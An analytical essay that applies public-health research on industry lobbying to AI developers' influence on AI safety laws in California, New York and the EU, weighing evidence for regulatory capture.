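# Industry Influence on AI Safety Rules, Judged by Research on the Commercial Determinants of Health

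## What commercial determinants research is, and which AI rules it is applied to

The commercial determinants of health are the ways companies affect people's health, for better or worse. The term also refers to the branch of public health research that studies them. Its best-known findings concern cigarettes, alcohol and processed food, but a good part of the research examines how manufacturers lobby, pay for research, threaten lawsuits and offer to regulate themselves when a government considers a tax or an advertising ban. AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them), now face safety laws and try to shape them. This raises the question of whether methods that worked for studying tobacco companies also work for studying AI developers.

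### The field and its history

*Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), the first paper of a series in *The Lancet*, defines the subject as "the systems, practices and pathways through which commercial actors drive health and equity", and later reviews have adopted this definition. "Commercial actors" includes everyone from a market stallholder to a multinational, as well as the think tanks and business associations that argue a company's case, sometimes with its funding and while appearing independent. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Commercial determinants of health* (2024) defines them more plainly as "private sector activities that affect people's health, directly or indirectly, positively or negatively", and lists lobbying and research funding among the examples. WHO's topic page of the same name adds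 the political and economic systems that make those activities possible.

Suspicion of industry predates the term "commercial determinants of health." The editorial *Acting on the Commercial Determinants of Health* recalls that the health policy scholar Ilona Kickbusch warned in 1986 about the "powerful interest groups" that stand in the way of health promotion. Researchers lacked a view from inside a company until the 1990s, when litigation made millions of internal tobacco industry documents public. *Corporate Political Activity* (Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues, 2023) traces a wave of research to that release.

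Researchers sorted the tobacco companies' conduct into catalogues of tactics, then tested the catalogues on other industries. They applied one catalogue from 2014 to alcohol marketing in 2016 and to gambling advertisements on Australian television in 2018. The tactics matched closely but not exactly. Tobacco companies tended to predict catastrophe if a law passed, whereas alcohol companies, on road safety, backed measures such as education campaigns, which have little effect on sales.

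*Commercial determinants of health*, a review of research from Germany (Sell, Nigg and colleagues, 2026), says the term in its title was coined in 2012 or 2013 and became popular in 2016, when Kickbusch returned to the subject. In McKee and Stuckler's (2018) summary of that later work, Kickbusch describes companies exerting influence through marketing, lobbying, long supply chains and displays of social responsibility that cover for a bad reputation. Researchers have since begun to study the fossil fuel, firearms, pharmaceutical and finance industries as well.

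The field has grown because of the death tolls. Gilmore and colleagues attribute 19 million deaths a year, or 34% of all deaths worldwide, to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels, based on 2019 figures. With higher estimates for diet, air pollution and alcohol from other studies, their total reaches 33 million. *Commercial Determinants of Noncommunicable Diseases in the WHO European Region* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2024) attributes 2.7 million deaths a year in the region to the same four products and to hazards at work. These estimates vary considerably with the method used. WHO's separate estimate for alcohol in the region is more than double the one included in that total. The estimates also measure harm from products and working conditions, not the effect of lobbying on laws.

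Only part of the field bears on AI. Gilmore and colleagues sort what companies do into seven kinds of practice: political, scientific, marketing, supply chain and waste, labour, financial, and reputation management. Political practices, also called corporate political activity, are anything a company does to win favourable treatment or to prevent, shape, get round or undermine public policy, from ordinary lobbying to bribery. Scientific and reputational practices matter here too, because officials read research and care who they appear with in public.

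The literature is far from neutral, even though the definition is. Ulucanlar and colleagues conclude that the political activity of the industries they studied is "a corruption of democracy, not an element of participatory democracy". Sell and colleagues reviewed only articles that took a critical stance on corporate practices or used the field's name, and they excluded industry-sponsored research. These criteria are reasonable for mapping a critical literature, but the resulting review cannot show how often companies argue honestly or how often they lose.

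Technology companies are also a fairly new subject for the field. Of the 136 articles that Sell and colleagues found, 42 dealt with political practices, but only three covered information technology companies and two covered social media. Wilcock, Hopkin and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial Determinants of Health*, treat social media as a clear example of the field's new subjects, and a 2026 article in the *BMJ* calls AI a commercial determinant of health.

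### The AI rules at stake

State law matters most in the United States because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Three states have acted, but only California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), is in force today. It took effect in January 2026, and "frontier" in its title refers to the most advanced models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that under the law developers choose their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have powers to check their claims.

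New York's RAISE Act covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), they must register with the state, publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration opened in November, but the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027.

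The federal government could still change all this through preemption, which would bar states from making their own rules. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were regulating AI more six months after President Trump warned them not to. Morrison Foerster notes that the three state laws already let developers meet certain duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard.

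In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under its timetable, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can fine these providers from 2 August 2026. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties, which also bind providers that don't sign it.

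Technical standards and company promises have less legal force but still matter. A standard is an agreed document on how to test or manage a system, and company engineers often sit on the committees that draft it. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Companies also make promises of their own. For example, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Courts do not enforce a voluntary code like this on its own, but in California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

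### When influence becomes capture

People usually apply the term "regulatory capture" loosely, to mean that an industry has got its way with a regulator. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of US policy on general-purpose AI, defines it as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

Regulatory capture can affect the content of a rule, its enforcement, or the set-up of the regulator, for example by leaving an agency without the money to do its job. It can make rules stricter or weaker. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules that keep competitors out, and this is what most people in AI debates mean by capture. Wei and colleagues also include cases in which companies lobby for weak rules or none. They doubt that some accusations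 of capture are sincere, particularly when the company making them stands to gain.

Industry influence alone does not meet the test for capture. Regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. A developer that persuades a legislature to adopt a better safety rule has not captured it. If officials devise a bad rule without industry's help, that is a policy failure but not capture.

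The second part of the definition needs its own evidence, because a rule can suit a company without the company having obtained it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) spend much of their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* on the problems with inferring capture from who benefits. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will always find some. Their definition of capture requires "the intent and action of the industry itself", and an industry might equally benefit from official error, coincidence or a rule that also serves the public. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter adds that the interests of industry and the public sometimes coincide.

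In a frank private letter in 1892, Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission that regulated the railroads could be made of great use to them. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do.

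SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management, which many of them would presumably prefer to detailed orders. But there is also a public-interest argument for the law. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may lock in the wrong measures and late ones may leave people exposed, and they see the law as a way to produce the evidence that later rules will need. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Those moves do not make the argument wrong, and they are not evidence about how California wrote its law.

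Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false alarms are more common. Health researchers worry mostly about missing real cases, and with tobacco they had good reason to. Carpenter concedes in a ProMarket article that nobody has settled on the red flags that would identify capture. The sensible course with AI is to keep the strict definition and say how close each piece of evidence comes to meeting it.

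### Three questions for the evidence

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture for three things. The first is an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken. The accuser must then demonstrate that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Put as questions about an AI developer and a safety rule, and starting with the easiest to answer, these become:

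1. Did the company try to influence the rule?
2. Did the rule change because of it?
3. Did the public lose by the change?

Research on health-harming industries has produced several kinds of evidence, and most of them bear on the first question.

| Kind of evidence | Did the company try? | Did the rule change because of it? | Did the public lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues of lobbying tactics | Yes, and by which methods | No | No |
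| Internal documents and interviews | Yes, often with the motive | Sometimes, if officials explain their decisions | Rarely |
| Records of money, meetings and committee seats | Yes | No | No |
| Comparisons of company requests with the final rule | Yes | In part: a match, without its cause | No |
| Histories of individual laws | Yes | Often the best evidence, if they test rival explanations | In part |
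| Studies of who pays for research | Indirectly | No | In part, where biased findings mislead officials |
| Audits of voluntary codes | In part, where the company wrote the code | Seldom | In part: whether companies kept their promises, and whether it helped |

The third question is the hardest, because the answer depends on what one compares the rule with. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence has reduced a regulation's benefit but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement. A safety law that lobbyists have weakened can therefore be worse than the bill first introduced but better than no law. Health researchers can often estimate how much illness a weakened tobacco tax failed to prevent, but there is no comparable estimate yet for a law like SB 53, whose immediate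 product is information about risk.

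## Catalogues of lobbying tactics, and how well AI developers match them

To use a catalogue of lobbying tactics, researchers gather a company's statements and actions on a policy and match each one to a tactic in the catalogue. In 2026, a group of AI researchers published a catalogue for their own industry, to go alongside those from public health.

### How health researchers built theirs

Ulucanlar and colleagues wanted a single catalogue to cover tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and gambling. They searched four databases for peer-reviewed papers that classified corporate political activity and found 35, of which 11 contained an original scheme and 24 applied an existing one. They also interviewed seven people who had used the older schemes. A common complaint was that one tactic often fitted several categories. Academics, campaigners and policy professionals then tested drafts of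 the new catalogue in two workshops. They thought some overlap was unavoidable, because a company often does one thing for several reasons, and they asked for fewer, broader categories.

Finally, the team tried the catalogue on seven published case studies, two for each industry except gambling, for which they found only one. They judged it fit for purpose and added some practices and arguments missing from the draft. The exercise mainly tested coverage, since all seven papers dealt with the same four industries and the team could add whatever was missing. It could not show whether a harmless company or a health charity would match the entries just as well.

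The finished catalogue has two halves, one for how companies frame an issue and one for what they do. Framing covers three subjects:

- **The actors.** The company is a responsible employer and an expert partner for government. Officials who want strict rules are incompetent or run a "nanny state", and critical scientists are ideologues.
- **The problem.** The harm is small, or a minority of irresponsible users cause it. Gambling companies, for example, talk about "problem" gamblers.
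- **The solutions.** Education and self-regulation work. Laws that apply to everybody are unnecessary, illegal, ruinous or bound to fail. Tobacco companies warn that a new rule will increase smuggling, a trade in which the industry has itself taken part.

The other half sorts actions into six strategies:

- **Access and influence policy-making**, for example by hiring former officials or by asking a higher level of government to preempt stricter local rules.
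- **Use the law**, for example by threatening a lawsuit that has little chance of success but will delay a policy and deter other countries.
- **Manufacture support**, for example by setting up a fake grassroots group.
- **Shape evidence**, for example by commissioning favourable research.
- **Displace public health**, for example by offering a voluntary code in place of a binding rule.
- **Manage reputations**, for example by sponsoring good causes or attacking critical researchers.

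The entries differ greatly in seriousness. They include both bribery and written submissions to public consultations, which any citizen may make. The list also counts "seek regulatory capture" as a practice, although capture in the strict sense is an outcome, which a company may seek but not achieve.

### A catalogue for the AI industry

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, did the equivalent work for AI. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They also read academic research and campaign groups' investigations, including work on tobacco, oil and drug companies. They ended up with 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories:

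| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving to companies they regulated, or owning a stake in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Industry consortia setting standards without other parties |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
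| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hyping products, playing down risks, funding research |

The team then coded 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the shared articles and 170 in the Reuters stories. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

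Shaping public discussion was the most frequent category, followed by elusion of law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and misinterpreted them in 14%. The team also counted ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, a public official held a stake in a company while in office.

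The researchers judged that nearly half the articles (49) also contained an argument that served to justify capture, and they grouped these arguments into 11 recurring narratives. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation" (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as the danger of falling behind in an AI race, came third, ahead of competitiveness (12) and the complaint that rules are unclear or inconsistent (7). Rarer narratives were that lawmakers don't understand the technology, or that they should let it mature before regulating it. Governments made some of these arguments too. Competitiveness was the most common narrative in cases where officials had adopted an industry's framing.

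A health researcher would recognise nearly all of this. Ulucanlar and colleagues list the arguments that a policy will reduce innovation, damage competitiveness, go further than the problem requires or clash with rules elsewhere. The University of Edinburgh's public summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, leads with the claim that AI companies use techniques similar to those of "Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil". But the techniques look similar partly because the study's team drew on research about those industries when writing its categories. The team did not code any coverage of tobacco or oil companies for comparison.

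### How far to trust the 249 instances

Two members of the team coded each article separately before comparing notes. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, a hard standard to meet with 27 options and several possible answers per article. They had at least one mechanism in common for another 44. For the other 35, more than a third of the total, they had none in common, even though their own team wrote the catalogue.

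They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one coder had classed a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The team then decided that coercion required an explicit threat, and removed the label. This method is reasonable, but another team using it could easily reach a total well above or below 249.

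Tobacco researchers had similar trouble. Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014) reviewed 48 articles for *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?* and disagreed only about which category an item belonged in. They disagreed more often when categorising arguments than when categorising tactics.

The choice of articles matters even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles and 3% of the Reuters stories, while moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. Birhane and colleagues had deliberately filled the shared pool with articles about regulation and the capture of public debate. They used that pool to check the catalogue and the Reuters stories for the counting, but the total of 249 combines the two.

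The Reuters set has its own bias. To narrow down more than 24,000 search results, the team kept only Reuters headlines containing at least one word from a list that included company names, "regulat-" and "antitrust". This filter picks up legal disputes, which may partly explain why law-breaking ranks so high. The 3% figure is also not an estimate of how much AI companies lobby, since most lobbying never makes the news.

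Counting law-breaking as capture is a problem, because a company that violates a privacy law has not changed the law or won over the regulator. If the story is that the regulator has fined the company, enforcement is working. Birhane and colleagues reply, in effect, that repeated violations cast doubt on enforcement and may make it normal for AI companies to operate outside the rules. That could be true, but showing it would require studying what regulators did about the violations. The mechanism "government adopting industry framing" raises a similar difficulty, because a minister may think that regulation harms growth without having been persuaded by a company.

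Birhane and colleagues say that their findings "do not speak to potential correlations or causal effects" between the mechanisms and what regulators decide, and that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. These limits are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. The study usefully catalogues conduct that could lead to capture and shows which arguments against regulation were circulating between 2023 and 2025, but it does not identify any rule that changed because of them.

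### Coding two AI developers' submissions

Companies' own words are often available and are a more direct source than news stories. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Just Security reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that replied, and TechTarget put the total at more than 8,700 submissions. Two of these submissions are a good test of the health catalogue because OpenAI (2025) argued largely against new rules, while Anthropic (2025) asked for some.

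OpenAI proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI cited SB 1047, a California bill that preceded SB 53, as an example. It counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and called them a patchwork that "risks bogging down innovation". It added that such laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

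Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests models, and to expand government testing capacity. It wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. It wanted tighter export controls on chips and new security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI. It also warned that American developers might have to move operations overseas if the country could not supply enough electricity.

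Here is how the two documents fare against nine of the catalogue's entries:

| Entry in the health catalogue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Industry is a key economic actor | Yes: AI will bring prosperity and jobs | Yes: one of the ten most valuable private US companies |
| Industry is a legitimate policy partner | Yes: offers government access and knowledge | Yes: wants tests developed with AI companies |
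| Industry champions health (here, safety) or supports the policy | Partly: backs technical standards for security risks | Yes: backs required testing if evidence warrants it |
| Critics and officials are incompetent or have hidden motives | No | No |
| The harm is minor or exaggerated | No | No |
| Solutions should be voluntary | Yes | Partly: wants government to encourage disclosure |
| Policy will damage business and the economy | Yes: state AI laws | Yes, but about energy supply, not safety rules |
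| Preemption of stricter local rules | Yes | No |
| Threats to relocate | No | Arguably: the warning about electricity |

With doubtful cases included, each company matches six of the nine entries. A different selection would give different scores, but the tie still counts against treating a high score as a sign of hostility to regulation. One company was asking the federal government to remove state safety rules, while the other was willing to accept a legal duty to test its own products.

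The entries that neither company matches are more informative. Playing down the harm is central to the health catalogue's account of industry framing, but neither developer did it here. OpenAI listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the risks that advanced models make worse. Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in its latest model's ability to help with biological weapons.

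Some of the matches depend on how charitable the coder is. Anthropic's remark about moving overseas could be a threat or a forecast, and a coder can't tell which from the words alone. Other parallels with tobacco are closer but still prove little. OpenAI asked the US government to prevent "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright regimes on American AI companies. Savell and colleagues describe a similar request in 1992, when the tobacco industry asked a British consular official in Sydney for help while Australia was considering plain cigarette packets. But companies in many industries ask their governments for this kind of help, and the parallel has no bearing on whether the foreign rule is a good one.

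### When support and opposition both count

The main weakness of the method, shown in the third row of the table, is that almost any public position on a bill counts as a match. A company that opposes a safety bill matches the entries on unacceptable solutions. If it suggests a voluntary code instead, that counts as policy substitution. If it backs the bill, it counts as posing as a champion, because the catalogue lists "Corporations support the proposed policy" under "Industry is champion of public health". The number of matches therefore does not show whether a developer wants to weaken the bill or wants it to pass.

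Ulucanlar and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to companies' "hyper-adaptability", a continuous ability to change positions and methods to suit the circumstances. Their examples are convincing enough. Industries have, for instance, attacked population-wide policies as both too heavy-handed and too simplistic. But once hyper-adaptability is part of the theory, any behaviour can be taken as support for it, because companies are either following the playbook or adapting it.

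Support for a policy can be a tactic. A company might endorse a weak bill to head off a stronger one, or praise a bill in public while lobbying against it in private. Detecting this requires evidence of what the company did in private or what it expected to gain, which coding its public statements doesn't provide.

The objection is weaker against records of actions. In *Political Considerations When Monitoring the Commercial Determinants of Health*, Lacy-Nichols, Jones and Cullerton (2024) write that when they examined lobbying and political donations, they sometimes found that the largest companies and industry associations had not taken part. Donation records can show no activity, which is rare when researchers code public statements. They add that weak disclosure rules may have hidden some of the activity.

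Ulucanlar and colleagues answer the objection by saying that they built the catalogue as a tool to document, predict and counter what companies do, and they advise users to consider the context before classifying anything. Savell and colleagues make the same case for their tobacco catalogue with numbers. Counting each item at most once per policy, they found direct lobbying 23 times, the argument that a rule infringes a company's legal rights 20 times and the promotion of voluntary codes 18 times. Most tactics turned up in several parts of the world, although they found preemption only in the United States. They call the counts crude because they depend on what earlier researchers chose to study. Even so, an official drafting an advertising ban can prepare for the legal argument and the voluntary code, whether or not the company is sincere.

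This answer supports using a catalogue to prepare for lobbying, but not using a list of matches as an accusation. It also suggests a better test for AI. Before a legislature takes up a bill, researchers could write down which tactics in the catalogue a given developer will use and which it won't, and then check. OpenAI's request for preemption would have been easy to predict, but Anthropic's offer to accept required testing would have been harder, unless the prediction allowed for support as well as opposition.

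*A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities* (Leão, 2025) uses the catalogue to interpret the conduct of social media companies, chiefly Meta. After years of lobbying against regulation, Meta asked in early 2020 for more regulation of political advertising. It then hired outside fact-checkers, and in 2025 it announced that it would drop them, which Leão links to the free speech argument. Leão classifies both the self-regulation and its reversal as tactics in the catalogue, and explains the change as adaptation to the political climate. The article is a commentary based on selected examples, and Leão says that a systematic analysis of these companies is still needed.

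Pulido Valente and Cunha Filho (2025), in *Real-World Application of Unhealthy Commodity Industries’ Corporate Political Activity Research*, were more systematic. They collected 147 statements that five Portuguese alcohol trade associations made on their websites and in the press in 2022 and 2023. Every framing category appeared. In more than half the statements, the associations presented the industry as a good actor that supports rural jobs and national heritage. In the next largest group, they attacked measures such as mandatory warning labels. Single statements often combined several frames, for instance by recommending self-regulation as both responsible and less burdensome for businesses. The researchers found the catalogue particularly useful for explaining corporate influence to health professionals new to the subject.

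The researchers could say much less about what the associations did, because public sources showed too little of the six action strategies for a systematic analysis. They concluded that tracing these strategies would take leaked communications, financial disclosures and whistleblowers. They also noted that a minister who opposes alcohol taxes may repeat the industry's arguments out of ideology or shared economic interests, without any contact with it. The catalogue does not clearly distinguish that minister from one the industry has persuaded.

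## Internal documents and interviews: what companies wanted, and why some ask to be regulated

Categorizing a company's public statements shows which arguments it uses, but not whether it believes them. Lawsuits largely answered that question for tobacco companies by forcing them to hand over internal documents. AI developers have disclosed nothing comparable, so the evidence about their motives comes from interviews with outsiders, a handful of leaks and inferences from the rules they ask for.

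### How the tobacco papers came out

In 1994 a former paralegal leaked several thousand pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The first research on internal industry documents appeared the next year, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 paper on the lessons of tobacco policy. By then, US states were suing the industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. Their lawyers collected millions of documents through discovery, a court procedure that requires each side to hand over relevant records. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents. The settlement also required the companies to put their documents online.

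The University of California, San Francisco set up a permanent archive of industry documents in 2002. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*, a *New England Journal of Medicine* review by Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues (2026), reports that the archive holds more than 24 million documents from six industries: tobacco, pharmaceuticals, opioids, fossil fuels, food and chemicals. Chartres and colleagues value these documents as firsthand accounts of what employees knew, when they knew it and how their companies tried to delay regulation.

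A dated internal memo can show that a company knew about a danger when it denied it in public. According to the review, the chemical makers DuPont and 3M learned in 1980 that two of eight DuPont employees who had been pregnant while working there had given birth to children with eye or facial defects. DuPont told its staff that it had no evidence of harmful exposure. Tobacco companies spent the 1980s denying that nicotine was addictive. Their trade body, the Tobacco Institute, gave a legal reason for this in an internal memo, warning that companies could not defend smoking as a free choice in court if the smoker was addicted.

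Internal documents can also reveal the purpose of a policy that looks public-spirited. A 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary codes on marketing and labelling did not work. Companies promoted the codes anyway to avoid binding rules and stay on good terms with governments. In the United States, the Tobacco Institute created a "Consumer Tax Alliance" to oppose a cigarette tax, then asked beer and liquor groups for most of the money so that the opposition would look broad. *Hiding in the Shadows*, another study of company documents, describes Philip Morris using trade associations in the same way against ingredient disclosure rules in Massachusetts.

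Internal documents show what a company tried to do much better than they show whether it worked. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a far lower limit on phosphine, a poisonous gas used to kill insects in stored tobacco, the industry formed a lobbying group and hired a former agency scientist to write an article playing down the risk. The agency dropped the new limit. Chartres and colleagues treat this as a case of policy capture, and it may well be one, but company files cannot show how much weight agency officials gave to the lobbying. Chartres and colleagues are also generous to their own method, crediting research on the documents with higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free laws and WHO's tobacco treaty without separating its effect from that of decades of medical evidence and campaigning.

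The archive is also a biased sample of company documents. Lawyers asked for documents that would help them win, companies withheld some of their own lawyers' advice, and researchers search the archive mostly for misconduct. A single memo may also record only one employee's opinion, as Olney's letter recorded one lawyer's. The tobacco findings are convincing because so many documents, from several companies and over several decades, support the same conclusions.

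### Philip Morris asks for regulation

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, is the best-documented example of a company that asked for regulation of its own product. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. The tobacco companies challenged this in court and won at the Supreme Court in 2000.

By then Philip Morris was planning for the opposite outcome. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* describes a 1999 internal presentation that tracked proposed rules in Canada, the European Union and elsewhere. In it, the company called it "desirable to work with regulators" to answer open scientific questions about less harmful cigarettes. The FDA had just commissioned a scientific report on such products, and the company's regulatory and scientific departments began working out how to get involved.

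Philip Morris also changed course in other ways during these years. In 1997, after a run of legal defeats, it conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". It also began funding programmes to help young people quit. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, trace this funding to the company's concerns about regulation. Soon after winning in the Supreme Court, Philip Morris announced that it wanted Congress to give the FDA the same authority that it had just helped to defeat.

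In an earlier study of the company's papers, *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone found that the company sought regulation because it was worried about its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. Executives expected regulation to make the business look legitimate and responsible. They also expected it to help in lawsuits, since a company that sells a legal, regulated product to informed adults is harder to sue successfully than one that hides what it knows.

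The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Congress passed in 2009, gave the FDA power over how companies make and market cigarettes. It banned sweet and fruit flavours, prohibited the words "light" and "mild" on packets without the agency's permission, and required the agency's clearance for new products. But it left menthol cigarettes on sale and barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or cutting their nicotine to zero.

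Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes in the country. Its main rivals opposed the law and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising and new products make it harder to take customers from the market leader. Yet the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups also supported the law, because they preferred an agency with incomplete powers to one with none.

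The papers show that the company had selfish reasons, which explain what it did without assuming that it cared about smokers. That does not make the Act a bad law. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, it would be weak capture at most, and only if one can show that the company obtained the limits on the FDA's powers and that the public would have been better off without those limits.

### What 17 interviews found

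The nearest equivalent for AI is the interview study that Wei and colleagues carried out in January and February 2024. They chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public, and they kept participants anonymous. The 17 interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, six people or groups from US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four experts from European think tanks.

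Each participant saw a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. The most common answers were:

| Form of influence | Interviews | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers who in turn influence officials |
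| Information management | 9 | Sharing facts selectively, withholding them or misleading officials |

These are counts of opinions, and the table that participants saw may have prompted some of them. The researchers also did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. That choice protects the study from corporate spin, but it also excludes the people who could best explain the companies' reasons.

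Most participants did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their main fear was that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI companies had no market to defend because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars.

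The first of those reasons no longer holds. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) states that Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026, and the company has since sold shares to the public. The second reason still counts against the idea that developers fear start-ups, but it matters less to competition between companies that can all afford the training.

Participants disagreed about why some companies ask for rules. One thought that certain companies put public safety first. Another thought the concern could be sincere but that more self-interested people might exploit it. A third said companies can gain politically by supporting rules against a competitor's unpopular practice. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that they would have to change little and others would have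 to catch up.

### What has come out of the AI companies

The best-known disclosure is a paper about the EU's AI Act that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, which *TIME* magazine obtained in 2023 through a freedom of information request. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that carries stricter duties under the Act. By the time the paper became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues cite *TIME*'s report as evidence that many companies support rules less in private than in public, and Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* accuses OpenAI of posturing.

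The contrast is real, but OpenAI may have changed its mind in the several months between the paper and Altman's best-known public appeals, during which ChatGPT came out. The paper was also written for officials, so it shows what the company requested and which arguments it thought would persuade them, but not how it discussed its reasons internally.

Court cases have produced a little of that evidence. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, made some early emails public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk and wrote that it would of course support regulation. He had no product to protect then, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But he was also trying to win over Musk, who was already worried about AI.

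Whistleblowers have mostly described how companies treat safety work and the staff who criticise it. In 2024, for example, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged people from taking concerns to regulators. If they are right, these agreements would help explain why so little has become public, but the complaint is not direct evidence about lobbying.

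The most useful leak so far is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published it in October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

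Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points to other provisions. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The judge would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators, but would have to weigh the harm that a ban would do to the developer and its users. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. The federal law would override state safety laws, including California's SB 53. Hashim grants that the draft handles company security and automated AI research better than the main rival bill in Congress, but judges it much weaker overall.

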